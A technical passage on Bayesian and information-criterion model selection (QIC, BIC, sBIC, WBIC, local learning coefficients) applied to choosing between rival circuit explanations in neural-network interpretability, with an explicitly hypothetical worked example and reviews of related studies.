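LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, replace the fixed penalty with one computed for the model, the sample size and the fitting method at hand. Their frequentist information criterion, QIC, has the same aim as AIC, which is good prediction. When no formula is available, the analyst finds the penalty by simulation:

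1. Fit the model to the real data and record the total loss.
2. Treat the fitted model as the truth and simulate many data sets of the same size from it.
3. Refit the model to each simulated data set. Record its loss on that data set and its expected loss on a new one.
4. Average the gap between the two losses. This is the penalty to add to the loss from step 1.

For a regular model with plenty of data, the result equals AIC's penalty, which is the number of parameters. If the model is singular or data is limited, the result can be much smaller or much larger.

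LaMont and Wiggins simulated 100 waiting times from a mixture of four exponential distributions with similar rates, then compared a four-component model with a one-component model. The four-component model has seven parameters, but its true penalty was only 3.3 nats because the rates are hard to tell apart. The QIC penalty averaged 3.5 nats, while the AIC penalty was 7 and the BIC penalty was 16.1.

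| | AIC | BIC | QIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the four-component model | 36% | 2% | 81% |
| Average excess loss on 100 new observations (nats) | 4.02 | 5.24 | 2.17 |

In this case the true model was also the better predictor, so BIC's preference for one component was wrong by either standard.

A search can make the true penalty much larger than the parameter count. LaMont and Wiggins fitted a seasonal signal by adding waves one at a time, always choosing the strongest one left. Once the real waves had been added, the strongest one left was the largest of many noise terms. With 100 time points, they put the penalty for such a wave at about 9.2 nats, compared with 1 for AIC and 2.3 for BIC. AIC therefore kept adding waves that were only noise.

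A search for the best attention head has the same structure. Suppose 144 heads have no real effect, but noise independently gives each one an apparent effect. A more precise version of LaMont and Wiggins's formula gives a penalty of about 8 nats for choosing the strongest. Half of this, about 4 nats, is an apparent improvement in fit, and the other half is lost accuracy on new data. The log 144 penalty (5.0 nats) for choosing one of 144 heads is therefore just enough to cancel the typical apparent improvement.

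Two models with the same number of parameters can also need different penalties. LaMont and Wiggins compared a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, on tracks of five steps. Each model has one parameter, but the penalties are 1.67 for the Gaussian and 1.25 for the Laplace. On single tracks generated by the Laplace distribution, QIC chose correctly 61% of the time, leave-one-out cross-validation 53% and AIC 34%. Cross-validation had little bias here, but its estimate varied a lot from track to track.

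QIC suits circuit research because its simulation can repeat the whole search for an explanation, including stopping rules, so the penalty also covers the search. The simulation can also preserve dependence between observations, such as interventions that share a prompt. The weakness is that step 2 assumes the fitted model is true. When LaMont and Wiggins fitted one component to the four-component data, QIC's penalty was 1.01, but the true penalty was 1.77. They also acknowledge that QIC can stay biased at singular points however large the sample is.

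### Mixtures that keep growing

All the simulations above except the seasonal signal included the true model among the candidates. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied mixture models when the true model is missing. Suppose a biologist fits a mixture of bell curves to gene-activity measurements from several types of cell, but the measurements for each type are slightly skewed. Cai and colleagues proved that, as the data accumulate, the posterior probability of any given number of bell curves then tends to zero, even if that number matches the true number of cell types.

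The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. Second, mixtures of, say, four bell curves can't get arbitrarily close to a distribution that isn't a mixture of bell curves, so the posterior probability of four components goes to zero. The same argument applies to any other number of components. The theorem requires that mixtures with enough components can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely. It covers bell curves with unknown means and variances in any number of dimensions.

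Cai and colleagues illustrated this with measurements from mouse brain cells and from lung tissue. Given enough data, the posterior concentrated on a narrow range for the number of components, but that range moved upward as they added more data. A narrow posterior is therefore poor evidence that the number of components is right.

Criteria with lighter penalties select spurious components at smaller sample sizes. Suppose an extra Gaussian component corresponds to nothing real but reduces the misfit by 0.001 nats per observation. Its mean, variance and weight are all unknown, so BIC adds a penalty of 1.5 log $n$ and starts to select the component at about 14,000 observations. sBIC with a uniform prior on the weights adds only about 0.5 log $n$ for a surplus component, and starts to select it at about 5,000. The penalty for a singular model is correct assuming the model contains the true distribution,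 but it gives less protection against spurious components when that assumption fails.

Many analysts set a maximum number of components. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum, so the result is just the analyst's own choice. Coarsened likelihoods avoid this by limiting the effective sample size.

A preference for the largest model allowed can thus have two causes, and more data helps distinguish them. If the penalty is too light but the true model is among the candidates, the chosen size tends to fall as the sample grows. In the survey with 15 questions and $\phi=6.5$, for instance, sBIC chose too many classes in 49 of 100 samples with 50 respondents, but in none with 1,000. If the models are misspecified, the chosen size tends to rise as the sample grows.

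### Why BIC can be consistent with the wrong penalty

BIC penalizes a surplus factor more than an accurate approximation to the marginal likelihood would. Even so, Nguyen and Hirose (2026) proved in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* that BIC is strongly consistent in factor analysis, meaning that as the sample grows, it eventually selects the right number of factors and keeps selecting it, with probability one. The theorem assumes a fixed number of measured quantities, a finite list of candidates and bounded parameters.

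The proof compares how fast the log-likelihood differences and the penalty grow with $n$. A model with too few factors loses log-likelihood in proportion to $n$, which eventually exceeds any penalty that grows like $\log n$. A model with too many factors gains log-likelihood by fitting noise, but Nguyen and Hirose show that this gain grows no faster than $\log\log n$. A penalty difference that grows faster than $\log\log n$ but slower than $n$ therefore leads to the right number of factors when $n$ is large enough.

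Consistency can't determine which multiple of $\log n$ is correct. For twelve tests and two real factors, BIC penalizes a third factor by $5 \log n$, while the learning coefficients that Drton and colleagues derived imply a penalty of $2.5 \log n$. Both penalties grow faster than $\log\log n$, so both are consistent. BIC's estimate of the free energy gets worse as the data accumulate, but the error only adds to the penalty on a factor that doesn't exist, so BIC still chooses correctly. AIC's penalty is 10 nats at every sample size, so the consistency theorem doesn't cover it.

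Nguyen and Hirose's proof doesn't contradict singular learning theory, because it concerns which model BIC eventually selects, while Watanabe's theory gives the size of the marginal likelihood. The theorem is a good reason to use BIC if you only want the number of factors and have plenty of data. But it gives no error rates for a sample of 100, and Nguyen and Hirose say they can't yet describe how the consistent penalties compare in finite samples. BIC's extra 2.5 log $n$ means it needs more data to detect a real but weak factor, just as it missed the weakest direction in the rank simulation.

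The theorem also allows some misspecification, but the correct choice then becomes the smallest number of factors that gives the best approximation among the candidates. If every extra factor brings the model slightly closer to the truth, the correct choice is the largest candidate. This agrees with what Cai and colleagues found for mixtures with a maximum number of components.

### Rivals that are equally wrong

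Under misspecification, Nguyen and Hirose's proof holds only if all the equally good best candidates share the same best approximation to the truth. They show what can go wrong otherwise with two models that have no free parameters. The data have a true variance of 1, and the models fix the variance at 0.5 and about 2.46, which are equally far from the truth in KL divergence. The difference between the models' log-likelihoods is proportional to $n$ times the error in the sample variance, so it typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

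With 1,000 normally distributed observations, the difference has a standard deviation of about 36 nats. An analyst who interpreted a difference of this size as log odds would report odds of more than a quadrillion to one for one model, but a fresh sample would be just as likely to favour the other. BIC does not correct this, because its penalties are equal for the two models here and in general grow only like $\log n$.

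Two non-nested circuit explanations could easily be in this position, with each wrong about different interventions. A large difference in free energy between them is then weak evidence unless it is large compared with its standard error. In the variance example, the standard error would also be about 36 nats, so comparing the two would reveal the problem.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
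|---|---|---|
| BIC chooses a smaller model than sBIC does | The extra structure is weak and BIC's penalty is heavy, or sBIC's penalty is too light | Compare the gain in log-likelihood with both penalties, then repeat with more data |
| The criterion chooses the largest model allowed | The penalty is too light, or the models are misspecified | Raise the maximum and repeat at several sample sizes. A falling choice suggests a light penalty, a rising one misspecification |
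| sBIC accepts an addition with many free parameters | The best fit has improved by chance | Simulate data without the addition and measure the typical gain from including it |
| WBIC favours the model with more parameters, and their priors are wide | WBIC largely ignores the width of the prior | Use more informative priors, or trace the whole temperature curve for the leading models |
| WBIC changes between runs | The sampler hasn't covered the posterior | Run it for longer and from different starting points |
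| The winner came from a search over many locations | The search found the luckiest candidate | Repeat the whole search on data simulated without the effect |
| Two non-nested rivals differ by many nats, but the winner changes between samples | Both are wrong by about the same amount | Compare the difference with its standard error, and look for interventions that each rival mispredicts |
| The best log-likelihood falls when the model grows | The optimizer missed the best fit | Use more starting points, including the smaller model's solution |

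## A worked comparison of two circuit explanations, with checks

No published study appears to have scored rival circuit explanations with sBIC, WBIC or a full marginal likelihood. He et al. come closest, but they test one claim at a time, comparing an averaged likelihood with the best likelihood of any mechanism that would make the claim false. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared learning coefficients with the effects of interventions on a bracket-matching circuit, but did not use the coefficients to choose between explanations. The example below therefore uses made-up data.

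### The data and the two rivals

Suppose two researchers disagree about how much information one component of a network passes to a later one. One says it passes a single variable, such as a bracket's nesting depth, and the other says it passes two, such as the bracket's depth and type.

They run 200 interventions. Each one overwrites three coordinates of the upstream component's output with independent random values of mean 0 and variance 1, and records five responses of the downstream component. Both researchers model the responses as

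$$y = Wx + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ holds the three coordinates, $y$ the five responses and $W$ is a 5×3 matrix. If only one variable gets through, every response depends on the same weighted sum of the coordinates, so $W$ has rank 1. With two variables it has rank 2. The noise, which stands for everything else that differs between prompts, has variance 1 in each response.

The data consist of 1,000 recorded numbers (200 times five). With $W$ set to zero, the sum of squared errors is 1,200. The best rank-1 matrix reduces it to 1,000, and the best rank-2 matrix reduces it to 984. With unit noise, the log-likelihood rises by half the drop in squared error, so the first variable adds 100 nats and the second adds 8.

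### The scores, line by line

For a matrix of this size, the learning coefficient of the rank-1 model is 7/2. The coefficient of the rank-2 model is 9/2 if the true rank is 1 and 6 if it is 2. All multiplicities are 1. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can divide every score by the rank-1 model's, which makes $L'_1 = 1$.

1. The ingredients are $\log 200 = 5.298$ and $e^8 = 2981$.
2. If the true rank is 1, the rank-2 model scores $L'_{21} = 2981 \times 200^{-(9/2-7/2)} = 14.905$.
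3. If the true rank is 2, it scores $L'_{22} = 2981 \times 200^{-(6-7/2)} = 0.00527$.
4. BIC always uses the second figure, so it gives rank 2 a probability of $0.00527/1.00527 = 0.0052$.
5. For sBIC, the quadratic has $b = 1 - 0.00527 = 0.99473$ and $c = 14.905$.
6. Its positive root is $L'_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-0.99473 + \sqrt{0.98949 + 59.619}\right) = 3.395$.
7. sBIC gives rank 2 a probability of $3.395/4.395 = 0.77$.

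So BIC is almost certain that there is one variable, while sBIC leans towards two. BIC switches to rank 2 when the gain reaches $2.5\log 200 = 13.25$ nats. sBIC switches when $L'_2 = 1$, and putting 1 into the quadratic turns this into $L'_{21} + L'_{22} = 2$. For a gain of $g$ nats that means

$$e^{g}\left(200^{-1} + 200^{-5/2}\right) = 2$$

which gives $g = 5.99$. The second term hardly matters, so the threshold is very close to $\log 2n$.

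### How often chance alone produces the gain

To see how much better the rank-2 model fits when there is only one variable, the researchers can simulate:

1. Take the fitted rank-1 matrix as the truth.
2. Keep the 200 upstream settings and generate new responses from that matrix plus noise.
3. Fit both ranks to the new responses and record the gain.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

If the one real direction is strong, as it is here, theory gives the answer without simulation. The strong direction uses up one of the five response dimensions and one of the three upstream dimensions. This leaves a 4×2 table of pure noise, and the rank-2 model fits whichever direction in the table happens to be largest. The gain is half the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix known as a Wishart matrix, here 2×2 with four degrees of freedom. *Distribution of the largest eigenvalue for real Wishart and Gaussian random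 matrices* (2012) derives exact formulas for such eigenvalues. In this case, for gains of about 6 nats or more, the chance of exceeding $g$ is very nearly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{4}\,(2g)^{3/2}\,e^{-g}$$

This comes to 6.5% for a gain of 5.99 nats and 1.3% for a gain of 8 nats. The average chance gain is 3.2 nats. When there is one strong variable, sBIC will therefore select a second in about 1 in 15 samples, compared with about 1 in 6,600 for BIC.

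Because of this caution, BIC misses the second variable more often than sBIC when the variable is real. If the variable's true strength equals the fitted one, a change of one standard deviation in it moves the responses by 0.28 noise standard deviations in total. In repeated samples of 200, sBIC would then detect the variable roughly 86% of the time and BIC roughly 24%.

A textbook likelihood-ratio test would give chance figures of 3.5% and 0.7%, about half the correct values, because it would use a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom for the rank-2 model's five extra effective parameters. *Nonstandard likelihood-ratio limits under semidefinite rank constraints* (2026) explains that the chi-square rule holds at regular points, and that a limit derived at a singular point may be a poor approximation when the truth is only near that point. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities*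 finds that Wishart eigenvalues play a similar role in factor analysis, and points out that singular points matter in practice because they make the chi-square approximation inaccurate nearby too.

How often a second direction gains more than 5.99 nats also depends on the strength of the first variable. With no real variables, this happens in only about 0.2% of samples, because the first fitted direction has already taken the largest piece of noise. With a weak first variable, the figure is between 0.2% and 6.5%. *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix* (2018) addresses the same dependence on the true rank in tests for economic time series by using a bootstrap, which means generating artificial samples from a fitted model. *Bootstrap Testing of the Rank of a Matrix via Least Squared* (2013) also uses a bootstrap, partly because large-sample formulas can be far off in samples of ordinary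 size. Simulating from the fitted rank-1 model follows the same idea. When the first variable looks weak, it is worth repeating the simulation with a weaker and a stronger one, since its fitted strength is uncertain.

### Changing the assumptions

The odds favor two variables by 3.4 to 1, or 1.2 nats. The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects this preference.

| Change | Gain from the second variable (nats) | Probability of two variables under sBIC |
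|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 interventions, same total gain | 8 | 0.56 |
| The 200 interventions are really 50, each counted four times | 2 | 0.12 |
| Prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of one variable | 8 | 0.60 |
| Noise variance of 1.5 instead of 1 | 5.3 | 0.39 |
| Add a rank-3 model that gains 1 more nat | 8 | 0.76 |
| Add a rank-0 model, first variable gains 100 nats | 8 | 0.77 |
| Add a rank-0 model, first variable gains only 25 nats | 8 | 0.55 |

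More data is the most useful check, because the gain from a real second variable grows with the number of interventions, while a spurious one gains 3.2 nats on average at any sample size. Of the 8 nats observed, about 2.5 would be fitted noise even if the variable were real. That leaves 5.5 nats over 200 interventions, or 0.0275 per intervention. At 1,000 interventions, a real variable this strong should gain about 30 nats. BIC's threshold would then be 17.3 and sBIC's 7.6, so both would probably accept it. sBIC's false alarm rate also falls with more data, from 18% at 50 interventions to 6.5% at 200 and 1.9% at 1,000.

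The extra interventions have to be new. The third row shows how much the result changes when we stop counting repeats of the same prompt as separate evidence.

The averaging in sBIC also uses the models' prior probabilities. In Drton and Plummer's general equations, each smaller model's score in $b$ and $c$ is multiplied by its prior odds against the larger model. With prior odds of 4 to 1 for one variable, $b$ becomes 3.995 and $c$ becomes 59.62. The root is then 5.978, and dividing by 4 gives posterior odds of 1.49 to 1 for the larger model. Simply dividing the original odds of 3.4 by 4 would give the larger model a probability of 0.46 and so favor the smaller model. Under the full equations, the preference reverses only at prior odds of about 7.5 to 1.

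The prior over the entries of $W$ is harder to check, because sBIC drops the bounded terms that depend on it. A difference of 1.2 nats in those terms would cancel the lead. In the exchange-rate data, slightly changing the prior moved the odds by a factor of seven, or 1.9 nats. With matrices this small, the researchers can compute both marginal likelihoods directly, under at least two priors.

Adding a rank-3 model to the list of candidates changes little, apart from the small share of the probability it takes. Adding a rank-0 model should not matter either, because the first variable gains 25 nats, which leaves rank 0 with almost no support. But sBIC averages over the possible true ranks, and if the truth were rank 0, the rank-1 model's learning coefficient would be only 3/2. Even with a tiny weight, that possibility multiplies the rank-1 score by 8.4 and the rank-2 score by only 3.0. This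 shift is an artefact of the averaging, since the exact marginal likelihoods would not change. When the choice of explanation depends on whether a model with so little support is in the list, sBIC is not accurate enough for the decision.

**Noise.** If the noise variance is unknown, both models gain the same extra parameter, so the difference between their penalties is unchanged. The gain becomes $500\log(1000/984) = 8.06$ nats, and the verdict is the same. Correlated errors can reverse the verdict if they raise the noise variance along the second variable's direction above 1.34. If that variable appears to push all five responses equally, a correlation of only 0.08 between their errors is enough, even when each error has variance 1. Responses taken from the same component will often be correlated at least that much, so the researchers should estimate the noise covariance instead of assuming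 the errors are independent.

The kind of intervention affects whether the experiment can detect the second variable. Setting the upstream coordinates to zero supplies only one value of $x$, which can't reveal a rank. Copying activations from other prompts supplies many values, but the second variable will be hard to detect if it varies little between prompts. The real part of the gain falls to a quarter when that variable's range is halved and quadruples when the range is doubled, provided the responses remain linear over the wider range.

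Components can also stand in for each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes OR-like circuits, in which either of two parts is enough. Corrupting one part in an intact run then changes nothing, while restoring the parts one at a time in a corrupted run reveals both. The reverse is true of AND-like circuits. A linear model fitted to only one kind of run could therefore miss a variable. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in which silencing a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain disturbed its activity only briefly, but when experimenters silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. The equivalent here is to change both candidate variables in the same run and add an interaction term to the model.

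### Calibrating on networks with a known circuit

All these checks concern one data set, and they don't establish whether the whole procedure picks the right explanation. Researchers can only test that on networks whose mechanism they already know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) supplies such networks by writing the weights directly. It compiles each step of a program in RASP, a small language for computations that transformers can carry out, into an attention head or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main building block of a transformer. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the stream of numbers that connects the layers. One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks. The MLP passes one number to the head, so a sound procedure should choose rank 1 there. Tracr also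 merges steps that can run in parallel into a single layer, so other programs provide layers that pass on two numbers.

The rank of $W$ counts independent numbers, which may not match the number of variables in an explanation. Tracr gives each category of a variable its own dimension, so a single variable with three categories can appear as rank 2. The researchers therefore have to decide beforehand how the independent numbers correspond to the variables in their explanations.

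Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary transformers to carry out known circuits, 86 in all. Their training combines three penalties:

- one for giving a different output from the intended circuit when both undergo the same interchange intervention
- one for changing the output when an intervention hits a component outside the circuit
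- one for getting the task wrong

They added the second penalty to an earlier method, under which components outside the circuit could still affect the answer. They kept training each of the 16 main networks until it passed every intervention test on held-out inputs. The resulting weights look much more like those of naturally trained transformers.

These networks guarantee that the built-in explanation is right. They don't guarantee that every other explanation is wrong, since Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations in a single small network. A fair calibration needs rivals that demonstrably fail on some intervention. It could run as follows:

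1. For each network, write down the built-in explanation and several false ones: one with a variable missing, one with a surplus variable, one with a variable in the wrong place.
2. Run the complete procedure on each set, including any search for locations, with the sample size, priors and noise model intended for the real case.
3. Count how often it picks the built-in explanation, how often it picks a false one and how often it declines to choose.
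4. Collect the cases in which it gave its choice a probability of around 0.77, and see whether it was right in about 77% of them.

The last count is the real test of sBIC's probabilities, but no one appears to have made it for circuits. It would also be imprecise. Even if each of the 86 networks supplied one such case, a hit rate of 77% would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Many of the networks can't supply a case, because a circuit with a single component has no other component to pass anything to. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, count 163 components in 84 of these circuits, fewer than two per circuit on average.

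Khan and colleagues labelled each of those components with one of five roles and a short description. They then asked AI agents to work out the roles by forming hypotheses and testing them with interventions. The agents chose the right label for 67–79% of components, depending on the language model they used. Always choosing the most common label would score 44%. The agents' written descriptions did worse, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wrong descriptions could be useful for calibration because they have often survived some testing, which makes them more realistic rivals than explanations that a researcher has broken on purpose.

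Geng and colleagues did a simpler calibration on ten InterpBench networks, again using KL divergence to compare equal-sized edited versions of a circuit. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, the version that behaved worse on new prompts scored better in 1.9% of pairs in the median network and 16.3% in the worst. When they used zeros instead, the figures were 24.5% and 70.2%. In one network, they compared the built-in circuit with edited versions of it. With zeros, the worse-behaved circuit scored better in 71.7% of pairs, and that circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. A likelihood computed from such interventions would inherit these errors.

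There is little reason to trust a procedure elsewhere if it fails on InterpBench, but one that succeeds could still have a much higher error rate on natural circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained the benchmark's networks to keep everything outside the circuit from affecting the output, and language models are not trained that way.

### When to report that the rivals are unresolved

Some rival explanations cannot be distinguished by any amount of data from one type of experiment. He and colleagues measure the information distance, in nats per intervention, from a mechanism to the nearest one that would make a claim false. If the distance is zero, no experiment of that type can establish the claim. They built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that respond identically at a chosen delay, so tests of inputs and outputs at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit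 as well gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A report that calls a comparison "unresolved" should therefore state which interventions the researchers used, since a different kind may settle the comparison quickly.

When the distance is positive, He and colleagues assert a claim once the likelihood averaged over all mechanisms is 20 times the best likelihood of any mechanism that contradicts the claim. The chance of ever asserting a false claim is then at most 5%, even if the researchers check after every intervention and stop when they like. For the 200 interventions above, averaging lowers the rank-2 model's log likelihood by about $6\log 200$, or 31.8 nats, and the factor of 20 adds 3.0 nats to the gain required. The second variable therefore needed to gain roughly 35 nats but gained only 8. If the second variable is real and contributes 0.0275 nats per intervention, the researchers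 would need about 1,600 interventions. The theoretical minimum for any rule with this guarantee is 109 interventions.

He and colleagues show that the standard can be met in practice. In seven language models, they certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of attention heads is enough for a task, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions. The usual practice of judging a claim from a batch of results was much less reliable. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, a batch of 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and a batch of 2,000 supported it 16% of the time.

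Short of a certificate, it is reasonable to call two rivals unresolved if any of these holds:

- they predict the same outcome for every intervention the researchers can run
- a defensible change of prior, noise model or candidate list reverses the winner
- simulations from each fitted rival often produce a gain like the one observed
- neither rival predicts held-out interventions well enough to be useful

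The example fails the second condition, because a modest correlation in the noise or a different prior over $W$ could reverse the result. It does better on the third. A gain of 8 nats or more occurs in 1.3% of simulations from the rank-1 model, while a gain of 8 or less occurs in about 30% of simulations from the rank-2 model, so the data fit two variables better. An honest report would say that the question is unresolved but the evidence leans towards two variables, give the gain of 8 nats with both thresholds, and state how many further interventions will decide the question.

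It should also give the size of the effect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* proposes measuring the share of variation that a circuit accounts for, as $R^2$ does in regression. The first variable accounts for 16.7% of the squared variation in the responses, and the second accounts for another 1.3%. Even if the second variable is real, its effect is small enough that someone who only wants to predict the downstream component can ignore it.

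### Two different algorithms

The calculation worked because one rival contains the other and mathematicians have derived the coefficients. Neither condition holds for the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication, for example, so sBIC returns each rival's ordinary BIC and the Wishart calculation does not apply.

Suppose two algorithms each make a definite prediction for each of 200 interventions, with an unknown error rate. Algorithm A mispredicts 12 and algorithm B mispredicts 20, and no intervention is mispredicted by both. Each model has one regular parameter, its error rate, so the penalties are equal and cancel. The maximum log-likelihoods are −45.4 for A and −65.0 for B. The difference of 19.6 nats, read as log odds, favours A by about 300 million to one.

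Those odds greatly overstate the evidence. The algorithms disagree on 32 interventions. A gets 20 of them right and B gets 12, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The standard error of the difference in log-likelihood, computed from the individual interventions, is 13.7 nats. The odds are so large because the calculation assumes that one of the two models is exactly true, with errors that occur at random. If A is right whenever B is wrong, then B's errors are not random, and neither are A's. The researchers would learn more by studying the 32 disagreements, which may point to a third algorithm that gets all of them right.

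Rivals with more parameters also need a complexity estimate. Ji and colleagues prove that if the matrix of first derivatives of a network's predictions with respect to a component's parameters has constant rank near the trained setting, the learning coefficient is half that rank. The same argument covers an explanation's own parameters, and the rank can be computed numerically. In the rank-2 model above, $W$ is a product of two matrices with 16 entries between them. When the true rank is 2, the derivative matrix has rank 12, which gives the correct coefficient of 6. When the true rank is 1, the rank of the derivative matrix varies between nearby settings, so the rule doesn't apply. This is exactly the case in which BIC's penalty is too heavy.

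To compare two different algorithms, researchers can use the derivative rank where it is constant and bounds or WBIC where it isn't. They can check the procedure by generating data from fitted A and recording how often it selects B, then doing the reverse. If it often selects the wrong algorithm in either direction, the sample is too small or the interventions are badly chosen. If it nearly always selects the right one in simulation but the real data give an intermediate result that neither simulation produces, both algorithms are probably wrong.

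## What the geometry of a trained network's loss can decide

A network's weights have a learning coefficient, which is separate from that of any explanation of the network. Researchers can estimate it around a trained network without knowing how the network works. This coefficient mostly can't settle disputes between explanations, but it does bear on which of several possible algorithms a network is likely to learn.

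### Sampling around the trained weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the learning coefficient measured only among settings near the trained weights $\theta^*$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* proposes an estimator that amounts to WBIC confined to that neighbourhood. There, WBIC is about $nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n$, so subtracting the first term and dividing by $\log n$ leaves the coefficient:

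$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(\theta)\right] - L_n(\theta^*)\right)$$

The average runs over settings drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{\log n}L_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right)$$

The second term in the exponent keeps the draws close to $\theta^*$, and $\gamma$ sets how close. In practice the calculation goes like this:

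1. Start at the trained weights and record the loss.
2. Take many small steps. Each step combines a nudge that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by $n/\log n$.

The sampler in the second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so people can run it on large networks.

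If the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate has a simple form. A direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a\mu}{a\mu+\gamma}, \qquad a = \frac{n}{\log n}$$

With 1,000 observations and $\gamma = 1$, a direction contributes 0.497 to the estimate if its curvature is 1, 0.296 if it is 0.01, and 0.007 if it is 0.0001. Each of these directions contributes 1/2 to the true coefficient. An estimate from finite data therefore undercounts directions that the data constrain only weakly, and it changes with $n$ and $\gamma$.

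### Two solutions, or two explanations of one solution

If two networks have the same architecture and the same training loss but run different algorithms, they sit at different points in parameter space. Each point has its own LLC, so it makes sense to ask which LLC is lower.

The LLC doesn't distinguish between two explanations of a single network, because the network has only one setting of the weights, and that setting has only one LLC. An estimate for one of the networks that compose permutations of five objects would apply equally to the matrix and coset accounts. Comparing the two by free energy requires the learning coefficient of each explanation's own parameters, which the LLC of the weights doesn't supply.

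The LLC can still be relevant if the explanations disagree about how freely particular components can vary. For example, if one explanation gives an attention head no role, changing the head's weights should not affect the behaviour.

### Two algorithms for checking brackets

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies the first kind of question with small transformers trained to classify strings of round brackets. A string counts as correct if its brackets nest properly, as in (()()). The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but doesn't nest, such as ))((. Two algorithms therefore get every training example right: "Nested", which checks the nesting, and "Equal-Count", which only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues had earlier tested networks trained this way on the omitted strings and found that they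 tend to learn one algorithm or the other.

From Watanabe's expansion of the free energy, the posterior odds between two solutions A and B are approximately

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\left(L_B - L_A\right) + \left(\lambda_B-\lambda_A\right)\log n$$

where $L$ is each solution's average training loss. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower LLC wins. The training set had 200,000 strings, so an LLC lower by 1 is worth 12.2 nats, or odds of 200,000 to one. Equal losses are a demanding condition, however. A difference of only 0.0001 nats per string is worth 20 nats, more than an LLC difference of 1.6.

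The formula suggests that training could be steered by changing the data so that the LLC of the unwanted solution goes up. Wang and Murfet estimated how the LLC around each solution would change if a given string had slightly more weight in the data, an effect they call susceptibility. They based the estimate on how the loss on that string and the overall loss vary together across the sampled weights. They did this for 1,024 strings in three networks that had learned Nested and three that had learned Equal-Count, then looked for the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups.

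Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of their length. Both algorithms reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data doesn't directly penalise either one.

Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 strings of the first kind and 19,000 of the second, and replaced some of the original incorrect strings with several copies of each. They measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the altered data, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset. The new networks' accuracy on the omitted strings (last column of the table) is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count.

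| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell most | Fell less | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of Nested, as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but both LLCs fell. Because the LLC of Nested fell further, the gap still moved in favour of Nested, and more networks learned it. Given the LLCs, the formula correctly predicted the direction of both shifts in what the networks learned, but the susceptibilities had wrongly predicted how the almost-equal strings would change the LLCs. Wang and Murfet suggest that this happened because susceptibilities describe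 very small changes to the data, and these changes were large.

The second shift is also less certain than the first. If every network scored either 0 or 1, a rise from 0.310 to 0.497 would be about 2.7 standard errors with 100 independent networks per dataset. But the networks were not fully independent, because each set of 100 combined ten starting points with ten orderings of the data.

The results may have a simpler explanation, which is that near-misses expose errors in half-formed versions of an algorithm early in training, regardless of which finished version the posterior favors. A rough nesting check seems likely to misclassify a string that goes wrong only at the very end, but a rough count does not. The experiment compared the altered datasets only with the original one. Comparing them with datasets whose near-misses were chosen by intuition, or because partly trained networks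 get them wrong, would show whether the LLC adds anything.

Wang and Murfet used the omitted strings, not the LLC, to find out which algorithm a particular network had learned, because the two algorithms disagree on those strings.

### Does training follow the posterior?

The odds formula describes Bayesian inference, but networks learn by gradient descent. Applying the formula to training assumes that gradient descent tends to end up in the solutions with the most posterior weight. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis. As evidence for it, they cite their own results and a 2021 paper by Mingard and colleagues, "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost".

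Their baseline fits a strict version of the hypothesis less well. If 0.310 is roughly the share of networks that learned Nested, the odds on Equal-Count were about 2.2 to 1, a log-odds of 0.8 nats. For odds that close with 200,000 strings, the LLCs would have to differ by less than 0.07, unless differences in loss or the terms the formula leaves out cancelled a larger gap. The gap may have been that small, but we would also expect a mix of outcomes if the starting point decides which solution a network reaches and training stops long before the network could move to the other.

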